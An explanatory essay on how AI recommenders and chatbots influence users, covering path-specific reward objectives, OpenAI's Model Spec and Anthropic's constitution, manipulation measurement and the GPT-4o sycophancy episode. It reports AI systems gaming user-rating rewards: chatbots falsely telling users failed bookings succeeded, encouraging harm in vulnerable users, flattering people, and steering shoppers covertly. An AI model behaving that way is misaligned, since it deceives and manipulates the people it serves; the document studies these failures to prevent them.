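The recommender has an incentive to control users' preferences only because its recommendations can change those preferences, which affect later clicks. Leaving preferences out of the reward doesn't remove this incentive, since the reward already counts only clicks and preferences still affect them.

Farquhar and colleagues therefore cut the arrows into the delicate state from both the action and the robust part of the world. If they cut only the arrow from the action, the agent could still reach people's preferences indirectly, through the robust part. They keep the arrow from preferences to clicks, so the recommender can still give people what they like. The cuts apply only when the reward is calculated, and actual recommendations go on affecting people as before.

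The calculation starts with a default action, which serves as the baseline. The designer forecasts how the delicate state would develop after the default action, and then scores every other action as if the delicate state had followed that forecast:

$$\text{score}(a)=\mathbb{E}\bigl[\,U(a,\,Z_{\bar a})\,\bigr]$$

Here *a* is the action being scored, *ā* is the default action, *U* is the total reward, and *Z* with the subscript *ā* is the course the delicate state would have taken after the default action. An ordinary agent's score would instead use the course the delicate state takes after *a*. Subtracting the default action's expected reward from the score gives the path-specific effect, the quantity computed for Berkeley, but doesn't change which action scores highest.

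The score combines two histories. The robust part of the world develops as if the agent had taken the action, and the delicate part as if it hadn't. Nobody can observe both histories at once, and Farquhar and colleagues point out that experiments cannot measure the score when the effects span more than one step. A designer can compute it in a simulation or approximate it with further causal assumptions.

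### The person on the path

The first experiment uses a toy world in which an agent tries to reach an ice-cream cone before it melts. The long path earns a reward of 1, because the ice cream has melted by the time the agent arrives. The short path earns 10, but a person is blocking it. The agent can shove the person into a river, which earns no reward itself but clears the path.

The ordinary agent shoves the person and gets a reward of 10. The path-specific agent treats the person's position as delicate and calculates its rewards as if the person were still on the path. Under that calculation, shoving the person and taking the short way scores zero, so the agent takes the long way for a reward of 1.

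| Agent | What it does | Average reward | Average reward if a shove cost 11 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | Shoves, then takes the short way | 10 | −1 |
| Path-specific | Takes the long way | 1 | 1 |
| Path-specific, with a 10% chance of a random move at each step | Usually takes the long way | 1.43 | 0.9 |

In this world, a designer could simply subtract 11 from the agent's reward for each shove. Farquhar and colleagues use this penalty only to check the results, because they intend the method for cases where nobody knows how to set a penalty.

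The clumsy agent in the bottom row sometimes knocks the person into the river by accident and then takes the short way, which is why it earns more than 1 on average. Farquhar and colleagues think this is often what we want, because the agent adapts to changes it had no incentive to cause. But this doesn't help the person in the river, because the method removes only the incentive to bring about a delicate state, and the agent is still free to take advantage of one that already exists.

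That freedom matters more when the delicate state is somebody's feelings. Before she used the chatbot, Ruth was afraid of running out of money. If the company had classed her mood as delicate, the chatbot would have gained nothing by making her more afraid. But it could still have learned which sales pitch works best on people who are already frightened.

### Ten types of user and ten types of article

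The second experiment uses a simulated recommender that Krueger, Maharaj and Leike built in 2020. It has ten types of user and ten types of article. At each step the recommender sees a sample of users and picks an article type for each. A user clicks with a probability that depends on how much that type of user likes that type of article, and each click earns the recommender one point. Two other things then change:

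- Users who clicked become more loyal, which means that they turn up more often in later samples.
- Users become slightly more interested in whatever the recommender showed them, whether or not they clicked.

Several recommenders, each a small neural network, run side by side for 2,000 steps. Every ten steps, copies of the most successful ones replace the least successful. This selection favours recommenders whose users have become loyal and predictable. Farquhar and colleagues changed the selection score to count the clicks each recommender would have received if users' preferences had followed a baseline. They treated preferences as delicate and loyalty as robust, and ran everything 100 times with different random seeds.

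Preferences drifted more slowly under the new score than under the ordinary one. The recommenders predicted clicks about as well as before, and the extra computation made training less than 15% longer. Loyalty still changed just as fast, as the researchers intended.

But the drift did not stop. Even a recommender that picked articles at random caused some, because users in this setup grow more interested in anything they see. An accurate recommender causes more drift than a random one because it keeps showing people topics they already like. Both cause drift without any incentive to change users. In the framework's terms, the users' preferences were not stable, so removing the incentive was not enough to protect them.

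Accuracy and drift are closely connected in this simulation, as a test of an older method shows. Krueger, Maharaj and Leike had tried to weaken the incentive by moving recommenders to a different set of users at every step, so that none would benefit from having shaped its audience. In the new experiment, their method slowed learning at first, and preferences drifted less. Later it made the recommenders more accurate, and preferences ended up drifting more.

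The experiment gives reasonable evidence that the method does what the mathematics predicts, but weak evidence about real readers, whose tastes do not follow a fixed updating rule. It also has no counterpart to the 11-point fine that would show whether the users ended up better off. Farquhar and colleagues write that, as designers, they "do not really understand" what good behaviour towards user preferences would be.

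### Is loyalty fair game?

The designer has to choose how to divide the world into delicate and robust parts, and the mathematics works for any division. Farquhar and colleagues assume that trying to influence preferences is "untoward", but that it is "fine to build loyalty by giving a good service". They list deciding what counts as delicate among the method's limitations and call it a complicated ethical decision.

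In the simulation, loyalty is almost by design a sign of good service, because it rises only when users click on something. A critic of addictive products would say that real platforms record only that people come back, and that people also do so for reasons other than good service.

*Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (Kirk, Davidson and colleagues, 2025) gives evidence for the critic's view. In the study, 2,028 British adults talked to a chatbot for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. Some versions of the chatbot sought a relationship with the user by joking, simulating emotion and confiding in them, while others avoided one. In the first session, people rated the relationship-seeking versions 11 points more engaging on a 100-point scale. By the twentieth session, the difference had shrunk to 4 points. Sadness at the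 end of conversations grew over the month, and it grew faster with the relationship-seeking versions. People rated those versions no more helpful than the others. Kirk and colleagues describe this as "wanting" diverging from "liking", and found no discernible benefit to people's psychological or social health.

*Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* reports experiments that found something similar over a much shorter time. When a companion app replied to a goodbye with an emotional appeal, enjoyment did not explain why people kept talking, but anger and curiosity apparently did. In a sample of 250 conversations that continued after such an appeal, about three quarters of the users said again that they were leaving, though a platform that measured loyalty by message count would have counted all of them as loyal.

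The critic's alternative has a drawback too. Suppose the designer classed both loyalty and preferences as delicate. In this simulation, a recommendation can affect later clicks only through those two channels, so the recommender would be scored on the current click alone. Its score would ignore the risk of losing readers, which helps discourage a platform from annoying them. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote et al., 2024) gives the example of a recommender that looks only one step ahead. It always chooses clickbait, because people click on it now and become disillusioned later.

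A designer might instead try to distinguish loyalty that comes from good service from loyalty that comes from habit or distress. But that requires a measure of why people return, which click data doesn't contain.

### Three versions of the untouched user

The designer also has to choose the baseline. Farquhar and colleagues describe three kinds and tried all of them in the simulation.

| Baseline | In the simulation | The "untouched" user |
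|---|---|---|
| Policy baseline | Preferences develop as if the recommender had picked articles at random | Someone who reads a random mix |
| State baseline | Each user's favourite type of article becomes slightly more of a favourite at every step | Someone who gradually settles into existing tastes |
| Fixed state | Preferences stay as they were at the start | Someone who never changes |

They consider the policy baseline the most principled if the designer has a trustworthy default policy and can simulate its effects. The other two are rougher substitutes for when those conditions aren't met. In the simulation, all three slowed the drift by similar amounts, with the policy baseline slightly ahead.

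The choice of baseline could make a large difference to a real person over several years. Suppose a man of 20 reads only about football but, without the service, would become interested in politics by 30. With the fixed state, the recommender gets no credit for political articles that only his later self would click on. With the state baseline, it would plan for an even keener football fan. A random mix might give him some interest in politics, along with nine other subjects. None of these describes what he would have read without a recommender, perhaps his father's newspaper.

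Carroll and colleagues object to judging a system's influence by either a person's initial preferences or the preferences they would have developed naturally. Using initial preferences can give the system an incentive to keep the person from changing, which Carroll and colleagues call "reward lock-in". In their example, a therapy chatbot trained on the initial preferences of a user who endorses unhealthy patterns of thought would encourage those patterns, even if the user would have come to question them. Using naturally developed preferences avoids this, but it excludes helping people change for the better in ways they wouldn't have managed alone. It can still reward bad influence if the person's natural preferences happen to favour it.

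These objections matter most where people use a system to change themselves, as in therapy or teaching. They matter less for a news site, where most readers would probably be content if the recommender were not built to change them. Carroll and colleagues also doubt that many real domains are stable, and cite the simulated recommender as evidence.

### A chatbot that sells a savings plan

The same choices come up with a chatbot, and a simple example shows how they affect the amount of influence that counts as illegitimate. Suppose a company's chatbot sells a savings plan. It can influence customers by giving them information about the plan, and also through the attachment they form to it over weeks of friendly conversation. The company tries all four combinations on similar groups of customers and records how many sign up. These figures are invented:

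| | Without attachment | With attachment |
|---|---|---|
| Without information | 20% | 29% |
| With information | 32% | 45% |

Using both channels raises sign-ups by 25 points, from 20% to 45%. Information alone adds 12 points and attachment alone adds 9, which makes 21. The remaining 4 points come from an interaction that occurs only when the chatbot uses both channels together.

Now suppose that everyone agrees to rule out attachment. How much of the chatbot's influence was illegitimate?

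The company might attribute 9 points to attachment, because that is what attachment achieves on its own. It might argue that the customers behind the other 4 points acted on accurate information, and that attachment only got them to listen. A consumer group might attribute all 13 points to attachment, because sign-ups would fall from 45% to 32% without it. If 10,000 customers used the chatbot, the two figures would differ by 400 sign-ups.

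Both sides accept all four figures but disagree about who is responsible for a sale that needed both channels, so more data would not settle the dispute. Splitting the 4 points evenly would give 11, but the only reason either side has to accept that is to end the argument.

If the baseline customer has no attachment, the path-specific objective credits the chatbot with the 12-point difference between 32% and 20%. It excludes the other 13 points, as the consumer group would like.

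However, the answer depends on when the calculation starts. Suppose a customer became attached last month, and the designer takes each customer's present state as the baseline. The baseline customer is then already attached, and signs up 29% of the time without information and 45% with it. The chatbot gets credit for 16 points, and only 9 of the original 25 are left out. As with the agent by the river, the chatbot got no credit for creating the attachment but can benefit from it afterwards. A company could follow the method faithfully and still get the figure it preferred by updating the baseline before each conversation.

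The objective also gives full credit for everything on the permitted path. If the information includes the fund's average return but omits its worst year, as in Ruth's case, a rule against attachment won't prevent the omission.

Omissions may matter a great deal in practice. *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* reports experiments in which chatbots steered shoppers towards sponsored books. The two strongest predictors of success were adding caveats about the other books and describing them flatly. Fitting the pitch to the customer came third. Lavish praise for the sponsored book showed no significant link with success, perhaps because the chatbots used it nearly every time.

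Those results can't fill in the four cells of the savings table with real data, because the models chose their techniques in response to each customer. A technique may have appeared more often with people who were easy to persuade anyway. Researchers would have to switch each channel on and off themselves to get that data.

### Conversational models since 2024

Researchers published little work between 2024 and 2026 on training or testing conversational models with a path-specific objective. *Experiments with Detecting and Mitigating AI Deception* (Sahbane, Ward and Åslund, 2023), a small earlier study, suggests one reason. It tested the method in two simple games in which one player sends a signal to another.

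In one game, a player who may be weak or strong chooses whether to defend or retreat, and an opponent who sees the choice decides whether to attack. Ordinary training teaches the player to always defend, which misleads the opponent when the player is weak. After the researchers cut the path from the player's choice to the opponent's decision, the player behaved honestly.

In the other game, a player knows a number and the opponent has to guess it. Usually both gain from a correct guess, but one time in ten the player does better if the guess is wrong. Cutting the same path prevented lying, but only by removing any reason to communicate. The player learned nothing, because influencing the opponent was its only way to earn anything.

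A chatbot would have the same problem if its designer classed everything in the user's head as delicate. The designer would need to block a narrower path, such as the one through attachment, and find some way to measure attachment separately from trust the chatbot has earned. Sahbane and colleagues prefer to check each strategy for deception and reject the ones that fail, which worked in both games. But their check runs through every possible situation, so it isn't feasible in an open conversation as it is in a game with a handful of moves.

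Several later projects have trained models to have more influence overall. *Towards Strategic Persuasion with Language Models* (Cheng and You, 2025) used rewards to make even small language models considerably more persuasive. *Successive Training Stages and Large Language Model Persuasion* (2026) reports a moderate gain from training a fairly small model on pairs of claims and persuasive arguments. Both measured success by how far opinions moved, which is like counting all 25 points in the savings example.

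In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) trained chatbots on thumbs-up ratings from simulated users. The chatbots learned to tell users that failed flight bookings had succeeded. In therapy-style conversations, they learned to encourage harmful behaviour in users who would reward this, even when only 2% of users would, and they treated the rest normally. Using another model to filter problematic conversations out of the training data helped in some settings, but in others the chatbots learned subtler forms of manipulation. In principle, a path-specific objective has an advantage over a filter because it would only need to identify the state that the influence passes through, whereas a filter has to recognize bad influence when it occurs. Williams and colleagues did not test this.

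The most similar training method for language models is *MONA* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025), which shares an author with the recommender paper. It removes a model's incentive to set up rewards for itself at later steps, but it does not prevent sycophancy within a single reply.

*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025) measured channels of influence without training a model to avoid any of them. Changes that made models more persuasive also tended to make them produce more checkable factual claims, while personalization added comparatively little persuasiveness. If the same were true of selling savings plans, a company that gave up personal appeals might lose fewer sales than it feared.

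Kirk and colleagues came closest to giving designers direct control of one channel. They made one language model, Llama-3.1-70B, more or less relationship-seeking by adding different amounts of a steering vector, a pattern of numbers, to its internal calculations. A company could use this method to make a chatbot less warm, and researchers could use it to fill in the attachment column of a real savings table, although this trial concerned feelings and habits rather than sales. The method changes how the model behaves but not the reward, so a company that later retrained the model to sell more could bring the warmth back.

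Somebody also has to decide which level of warmth counts as zero. Here, zero was the ordinary behaviour of Llama-3.1-70B and 1 was the warmest setting. The median model released in 2025 scored 0.28 on the same scale, so a company that took the typical chatbot as its baseline would start with a fairly friendly one.

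## Company rulebooks: OpenAI's Model Spec and Anthropic's constitution

OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, and Anthropic, which makes Claude, each publish a document in ordinary language about how their models should behave. OpenAI's is called the Model Spec, and Anthropic's is called a constitution. Both companies train their models to follow the text, so one sentence in it about flattery or pressure can affect a great many conversations.

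OpenAI released the current Model Spec on 29 October 2026. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), the company reorganized it around faithfulness to human intent, harm minimization, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz compared it with the previous text in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (2026) and found the "red lines" unchanged and the order of authority essentially the same. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), the version from a year earlier, describes both in detail.

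### The chain of command

OpenAI gives every instruction a level of authority. When two instructions conflict, the model should follow the one with the higher level.

| Level | Where its instructions come from | What can override them |
|---|---|---|
| Root | OpenAI, through the Spec and its detailed policies | Nothing in a conversation |
| System | OpenAI, through the Spec or messages it adds to a conversation | Root rules, or a system message from OpenAI |
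| Developer | The business that builds a product on the model, plus some defaults from OpenAI | Root and system rules; a developer can also switch off the defaults |
| User | The person in the conversation, plus some defaults from OpenAI | Everything above; a user can also switch off the defaults |
| Guideline | OpenAI | Everything above, even a hint from the context |

A "developer" here is OpenAI's customer. If Ruth's investment company had built its chatbot on an OpenAI model, the company would be the developer and Ruth the user. OpenAI and the company would both be designers in the sense used so far, but with very different powers. In September 2025, OpenAI renamed the top level from "platform" to "root" and placed it above OpenAI's own system messages, according to its *Model Release Notes*.

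A rule's level matters at least as much as its wording. A guideline-level rule against flattery would stop applying as soon as a user seemed to enjoy flattery, but a root-level one would apply to everyone.

Relatives, voters and other affected parties have no level of authority. OpenAI tells the model to consider the likely preferences of "third parties" when it interprets an instruction, but third parties cannot give instructions themselves. Web pages and quoted documents also have no authority by default, so an advertiser should not be able to take over a conversation by hiding an instruction in a page the model reads.

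### What OpenAI rules out and what it leaves to others

In one red line, OpenAI promises not to let anyone use its models for "targeted or scaled" manipulation, for undermining human autonomy or for eroding participation in civic processes. The promise applies to every product that runs on the models. However, it contains no definition of manipulation, and applying the five accounts to Ruth's conversation earlier produced five different answers.

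Some root-level rules close particular channels of influence. The model may not pursue revenue for OpenAI or any other maker of language models. In OpenAI's example, a user who is short of money asks about upgrading from the free plan. The model should compare the plans and mention that the free one may be enough, without gushing about the paid one. In October 2025, OpenAI added a root-level rule that discourages language that could isolate people or make them emotionally reliant on the model. The rule applies even when the user thinks of the model as a companion, and because it is root-level, on paper neither developers nor users can waive it.

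Mowshowitz reports in *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0* that the February 2025 version of the Spec bans targeted manipulation of political views at the platform level, so developers and users cannot override the ban.

Developers have much more room when they are selling things. OpenAI considers it acceptable for a shop called Acme to tell the model not to mention other shops and to steer customers back to Acme's products without running down the competition. The model may therefore steer customers for Acme's benefit, although it may not steer users towards a paid plan for OpenAI's benefit. The root-level rule permits only goals that follow from somebody's instructions, and a developer's instruction to "promote our riskier fund" would meet that condition.

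The Acme example doesn't settle what Ruth's company could have left out. Customers expect a shop to keep quiet about its rivals, but few people would expect a financial chatbot to give a fund's average return and skip the year it lost a third of its value.

OpenAI also accepts two limits in ChatGPT that it only recommends to developers. Personalization may not override any rule above guideline level, and people should be able to learn the important rules behind the model's behaviour. OpenAI acknowledges that users may not know what a developer has told the model. Ruth would have been somewhat better protected if she had asked ChatGPT about the fund.

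OpenAI allows the model some tact about honesty. When someone asks whether the tooth fairy is real, the model should reply that some people believe in it and some don't, because a parent may be listening with a child. On sycophancy, OpenAI compares the model to a conscientious employee. The model should not say yes to everything, but it should respect the user's final decision.

The October 2026 version expands on that last point. If someone is about to send an angry email, the model can mention that they might regret it. But in a passage Mowshowitz quotes, OpenAI warns the model not to treat its prediction of what a person would eventually decide as a decision the person has already made. This sensibly restricts the use of endorsement as a test of influence. Otherwise a model could justify almost any pressure by predicting that the user would be grateful later.

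The new guidance on memory seems less careful about influence. In Mowshowitz's summary, the model should use what it knows about a person without overgeneralizing or revealing private information, and should work the information in "silently or naturally" where possible. Silent use spares people needless reminders, such as a mention of their nut allergy before every recipe, but it could also let something Ruth once said about her father shape a sales pitch without her knowing.

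### Anthropic's constitution

Anthropic published a new constitution for Claude in January 2026. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic rewrites Claude's guiding principles*, describes it as a move away from training the model on a simple list of rules. Anthropic wrote it primarily for Claude, to give the model the knowledge and understanding it needs to act well. The company treats it as the final authority, so any other training or instruction should be consistent with both its letter and its spirit.

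Mowshowitz says OpenAI's document focuses on rules of action, while Anthropic's focuses on character and virtue. He thinks OpenAI's October revision, if anything, widened this gap. OpenAI removed sections that told the model to love humanity and be curious. Mowshowitz objects to OpenAI describing this as retiring style guidance, because he doesn't consider loving humanity a style.

OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* argues that models need to understand people's intentions and values so that they can use good judgement in situations their instructions don't cover.

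Under both approaches the AI company writes the governing text, but they leave different amounts for the model to decide. With a ranked list of instructions, a shop that uses the model can often work out in advance whether its instruction will be followed. A model that relies on character has to judge the instruction when it arrives. That should help with tricks the company didn't foresee, which salespeople keep inventing. It also makes the outcome harder to predict, and a customer who objects to it may have no clause to cite.

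### Three requests

Suppose a shop orders its chatbot to tell customers, falsely, that a discount ends tonight. A smoker asks a chatbot to shame her into quitting. A political campaign asks for messages tailored to each voter, based on what the campaign knows about them.

Under the Model Spec, the shop's instruction has developer authority, which outranks anything a customer types but not a root rule or a red line. Inventing a deadline for every visitor is, on any ordinary reading, manipulating people at scale, which crosses a red line. Where consumer law forbids false deadlines, OpenAI's root-level rules against breaking the law also prohibit it. So the shop can't authorize it. The customer can't sensibly authorize it either, because a deadline doesn't hurry someone who knows it's false.

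Ruth's deadline would be a harder case. The reduced fee did end at midnight, but the company planned to offer it again the next month. The company could say that its chatbot only reported a fact.

The smoker has user authority, and shaming her at her own request breaks none of the rules described above. OpenAI tells the model not to refuse unless the chain of command requires it, and users can override guidelines about tone, just as they can override the guideline against swearing by asking for a realistic pirate. Under the October 2026 version, the model might first check that she means it, because it should check when it expects that a person would not endorse a request on reflection. She can also tell the model to stop, since a later message replaces an earlier one at the same level.

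Her authority has limits. A health service that builds its own chatbot could forbid it to shame patients, and that rule would override her wishes. If she showed signs of serious distress, OpenAI's guidance on mental health would weigh against shaming her. She can also consent only for herself. If she asked for help shaming her brother into giving up, the model should take his likely preferences into account, but he would have no way to refuse.

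The smoker's request also shows why a list of forbidden techniques is hard to write. She knows what the chatbot is doing and she asked for it, so the influence is not hidden. On Noggle's 1996 account, it could still be manipulative if the chatbot made her feel more shame than smoking deserves.

The campaign's messages are targeted by definition, so whether they are allowed depends on whether they are manipulative. Sending a nurse the party's hospital policy looks like ordinary campaigning. It is no longer ordinary if the campaign learns from a widower's posts that he is frightened at night, and writes to tell him that his street will be unsafe if the other side wins. OpenAI decides where the red line falls between these cases. The campaign cannot move it, whether it uses the model as a developer or as a user, and the voter isn't part of the conversation with the model.

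Anthropic's constitution also outranks the instructions a shop or a campaign writes, which should all be consistent with it. But an approach based on character leaves more to the model's judgment. Claude would have to recognize that the shop wants it to deceive people, that the smoker wants help on her own terms, and that the campaign's request could mean either of two quite different things.

### From the text to the model

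A company can train a model to follow its rulebook in a few ways. People or another model can write conversations that follow the rules, and the company can train the new model to produce similar ones. A grader can also compare replies with the rulebook and reward those that comply, much as a recommender is rewarded for clicks. The Model Spec contains many pairs of sample answers, one marked as compliant and the other as a violation. OpenAI says the document partly describes its models and partly sets a target, which it trains towards and evaluates against.

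Training of this kind depends on the quality of its examples, and Mowshowitz's main new criticism of the October 2026 version is that many of its examples have obvious answers. Such examples don't teach the model, or the reader, what to do when two principles really conflict. That is a serious weakness in rules about influence, because people mostly disagree about the hard cases.

OpenAI does not claim that its models fully obey the Spec. It said this about the October 2025 version and again about the current one, according to *OpenAI重构AI模型指南* (2026), an article on the Chinese news site 凤凰网. The company is looking for new training methods to help its models learn the principles better.

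Flattery is an example of how slowly a rule can take effect. OpenAI warned its models against behaving "like a sycophant" in the October 2025 Spec. A year later, on the day it published the current version, it was still adjusting GPT-6 in ChatGPT to flatter people less. According to Releasebot's *OpenAI Models Updates & Release Notes*, the change applied to people who use ChatGPT without signing in and those on the Free and Go plans. The main GPT-6 model on the more expensive Plus and Pro plans did not change.

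Experiments by outsiders are less encouraging. In the shopping study described earlier, five leading models steered people towards sponsored products, largely without their noticing. Models seem to be good at following sellers' instructions, which compete with the rulebook.

### How Google DeepMind measures manipulation

Google DeepMind has tried to measure manipulation directly. In 2024, El-Sayed and colleagues published an account of persuasion harms that covers mechanisms, the ways a model persuades, as well as results. Akbulut and colleagues based their tests of Gemini 3 Pro on this account. They use "persuasion" for any influence aimed at changing what people believe or do, and "manipulation" for persuasion that deliberately subverts honesty, transparency and autonomy.

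They looked for eight cues in the model's replies:

- appeals to guilt
- appeals to fear
- maligning other groups
- making people doubt their surroundings
- making people doubt their own perception
- false promises
- pressure to conform
- false urgency or scarcity

The researchers chose these after consulting independent experts in psychology, sociology, political science and economics.

The studies covered public policy, finance and health, with 3,590 people in Britain, 3,749 in the US and 2,762 in India. About a third of the participants read the cards, a third talked with the model given only a hidden goal, and a third with the model also told to use the cues. The conversations lasted at least five exchanges. Afterwards, participants could act on their views, for example by signing a petition or giving up part of their payment for a trial of a food supplement. The researchers told them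 at the end that the petitions had no effect and the supplements did not exist.

The model with only a hidden goal is more informative about rulebooks, because it was also told not to invent misinformation or deceive anyone. The gap reported earlier, 8.8% of replies with a manipulative cue against 30.3%, suggests that the wording of instructions makes a large difference. But a ban on deceit does not remove every cue, partly because a model can frighten people or make them feel guilty without saying anything false.

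These percentages come only from the policy conversations. A second language model counted the cues, and Akbulut and colleagues had checked it against human annotations of 499 replies about policy.

The effects on people varied a good deal by topic:

| Topic | Model with a hidden goal, compared with cards | Effect of adding instructions to manipulate |
|---|---|---|
| Public policy | Changed more minds, and more people took up the petition | No clear difference |
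| Finance | Changed more minds, and more people staked their bonus | Strengthened more people's existing leanings |
| Health | Strengthened fewer people's existing preferences | Reversed more people's preferences |

The results also varied by country. Participants in India differed significantly from those in Britain or the US in 22 of 24 comparisons, but most comparisons between Britain and the US showed no clear difference. A company that tested its model only on Americans could easily misjudge how it affects people in India.

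Somebody also had to choose the cues, and the eight chosen do not include praise, warmth or selective facts. Everyone in the studies got a one-sided account, including the people who only read cards. A chatbot could leave out a fund's worst year and still have a perfect record on this measure. The smoker's chatbot would do very badly because it would appeal to guilt in nearly every reply, as she asked it to.

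### Should the company decide?

The best argument for leaving these decisions to designers is that they know the training target, see many thousands of conversations and can act fastest. OpenAI revised the Model Spec at least five times between September 2025 and October 2026, a pace few legislatures could match. In June 2025, it began withdrawing a version of its o4-mini model less than a week after release because automated monitoring had detected an increase in flagged content. Users sometimes object to such decisions, as they did when OpenAI withdrew GPT-4o.

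OpenAI also relies on people's freedom to leave. It gives developers broad latitude on the theory that those who impose overly restrictive rules on their users will lose them to competitors. This works reasonably well for restrictions because people notice them. Someone who wants to talk about sport will soon give up on a chatbot that discusses only recipes. But it works badly for influence, because customers who don't notice they are being steered have no reason to leave, and people who have become attached to a chatbot may stay even if it serves them poorly. Leaving also isn't an option for people who never joined the service, such as Ruth's husband.

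The obvious objection is that the companies make money from the conversations they regulate. OpenAI can answer that a root-level rule bars its models from pursuing revenue for the company, which is a better constraint than most shops place on their staff. But the rule applies only to the model, and OpenAI chooses the training and can rewrite the rule. Advertising will make the rule especially hard to maintain. A company such as Ruth's can also still give the model its own sales target.

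Another objection is that nobody affected by these rules gave the companies a mandate to write them. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) says the company wants AI that more people can "access, understand, and help shape", not AI that a few people control. The chain of command partly serves that aim, since it can let a smoker decide whether shame is a good way to quit. But OpenAI still had to make moral decisions with large effects, including that a shop outranks its customers and that the customers' relatives have no rank.

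The companies also point to openness. Anthropic argues that publishing the constitution lets people see which of Claude's behaviours it intended, make informed choices and give useful feedback. OpenAI drew on a public consultation when it revised the Spec in September 2025. Publication makes it easier to catch a company breaking its own rules. It helps outsiders much less with a rule they think is wrong, because the company decides what to do with their feedback. Ruth's husband can copy and circulate the Model Spec, which OpenAI has placed in the public domain, but nothing he writes has authority in his wife's conversations.

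## GPT-4o: users defend what the designer withdrew

GPT-4o was ChatGPT's default model for 451 days from its release in May 2024, according to *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles* (Wu, 2026). Many people grew fond of the way it talked to them, but OpenAI came to see part of that manner as a fault. When the company withdrew the model, thousands of people campaigned to get it back. Complaints about influence usually come from the people being influenced or their relatives, but here many of those being influenced wanted it to continue.

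### The April 2025 update

On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI rolled out an update that made GPT-4o noticeably more sycophantic. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the model flattered people and also validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. The company recognised the problem by Sunday 27 April, changed the model's system prompt that night and began restoring the previous version on Monday.

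When OpenAI trains a model, several reward signals score its replies on things such as correctness, safety, adherence to the Model Spec and whether users like them. For this update, OpenAI added a signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. OpenAI believes that this and other changes, each of which had looked beneficial, together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

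An example with invented numbers shows how this can happen. Suppose a frank reply scores 6 on the main signal and 3 on users' ratings, while a flattering reply scores 4 and 6. If ratings make up 10% of the total, the frank reply wins by 5.7 to 4.2. If they make up half, the flattering reply wins by 5 to 4.5, even though the frank reply still scores higher on the main signal.

OpenAI also tried the update on a small number of users before launch, and they seemed to like it. Some expert testers said the model "felt" slightly off, but the company had no pre-launch test for sycophancy and launched the update based on the users' response. It later called this the wrong decision. Users' approval was part of both the training and the check on it, so the check was poorly suited to catching a model that had learned to win approval.

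OpenAI first described the episode in *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, where it called the replies "overly supportive but disingenuous" and said it had relied too much on short-term feedback. It promised users a choice of personalities and said it was exploring "democratic feedback" on the default one. It later committed to blocking launches over personality problems even when users' reactions look good.

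Williams and colleagues had given a warning five months before the update, when they published the experiments described earlier. In those experiments, chatbots trained on simulated ratings learned to target the few users who would reward bad advice. The chatbots recognized these users from short background descriptions, which implied that some patients were gullible and overdependent on the chatbot and others made their own decisions. On standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity, the trained models often scored no worse than before, and sometimes better.

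The April update seems to have been cruder, since it flattered people in general. That probably helped OpenAI notice it within days. An update that gave bad but welcome advice to 2% of users would have raised the average rating without giving other users a reason to complain.

### Replacement, return and retirement

OpenAI wrote in *What we're optimizing ChatGPT for* (4 August 2025) that GPT-4o had sometimes failed to recognize "signs of delusion or emotional dependency". The company also said that ChatGPT should help people think through whether to leave their boyfriends rather than give them an answer.

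Three days later, OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5. Willison (2025) pointed out at the time, in *The surprise deprecation of GPT-4o for ChatGPT consumers*, that ChatGPT users had no transition period. OpenAI had trained the new model to flatter less, and overly flattering replies fell from 14.5% to under 6%, according to company figures reported by Gizmodo.

Users protested immediately, and on 8 August OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised to bring GPT-4o back for Plus subscribers. All paying users had it by 12 August, and Altman promised "plenty of notice" before any future withdrawal. OpenAI also made GPT-5 warmer, with more phrases like "good question". It said its internal tests showed no increase in flattery, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI updates GPT-5 tone to sound warmer after user feedback*.

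A less visible change in September let ChatGPT switch to another model partway through a conversation when it turned to sensitive or emotional subjects, regardless of which model the user had picked. People who had kept GPT-4o for those conversations could lose it in the middle of one.

On 29 January 2026, OpenAI (2026) announced that GPT-4o would leave ChatGPT on 13 February. Fifteen days is rather short for "plenty of notice". The company said that newer models now had the qualities people had missed, that users could adjust warmth and enthusiasm themselves, and that only 0.1% of users still chose GPT-4o each day. That figure is weaker evidence of low demand than it seems, because only paying users had been able to choose the model since August, and 0.1% of several hundred million people is still several hundred thousand.

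### What people meant by warmth

Warmth was both a selling point and a risk for OpenAI. The company released a warmer ChatGPT in November 2025, and Axios' *The risks of giving ChatGPT more personality* (2025) warned that this could endanger isolated or vulnerable people. Platformer's *OpenAI maps out the chatbot mental health crisis* reports that a month earlier, OpenAI had estimated that 0.07% of users showed signs of psychosis or mania each week and 0.15% showed signs of heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT. With 800 million users, that would be about 560,000 and 1.2 million people.

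Many users described the warmth as a comfort they had chosen. In *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human*, Lai (2026) studied 1,482 English posts from 381 accounts during the first nine days of the protest. About 27% of the posts expressed attachment to the model, and about 13% described relying on it for work. One person wrote that GPT-4o "brings me comfort and calms me down". Another, unmoved by GPT-5's abilities, wrote, "A lot of smart people are assholes." A third called GPT-4o a partner in a creative business and said that losing it without notice was a heavy blow.

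Other users objected to losing their choice. "I want to be able to pick who I talk to," one wrote, and another compared OpenAI to a "tyrant parent" who pulls the plate away and tells the child what they want. About half of the 31 posts that used the strongest language about lost choice, such as "forced", also appealed to rights or consent, compared with 15% of the rest. But 31 posts is a very small sample, and people who write "forced" may be more likely to write about rights anyway.

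Wu's sample is much larger, with 61,846 posts from 6,270 accounts between August 2025 and March 2026. GPT-4o mini sorted the reasons in the 22,879 posts that gave any, and a post could count under two headings. Trust and continuity of the relationship came up in 37% of these posts, the model's style in 31%, users' rights and the legitimacy of the decision in 29%, and the lack of an equivalent replacement in 28%. About a third of the posts about rights gave no other reason. These users were objecting to how OpenAI had decided, and their objection would stand even if GPT-4o's warmth had helped no one.

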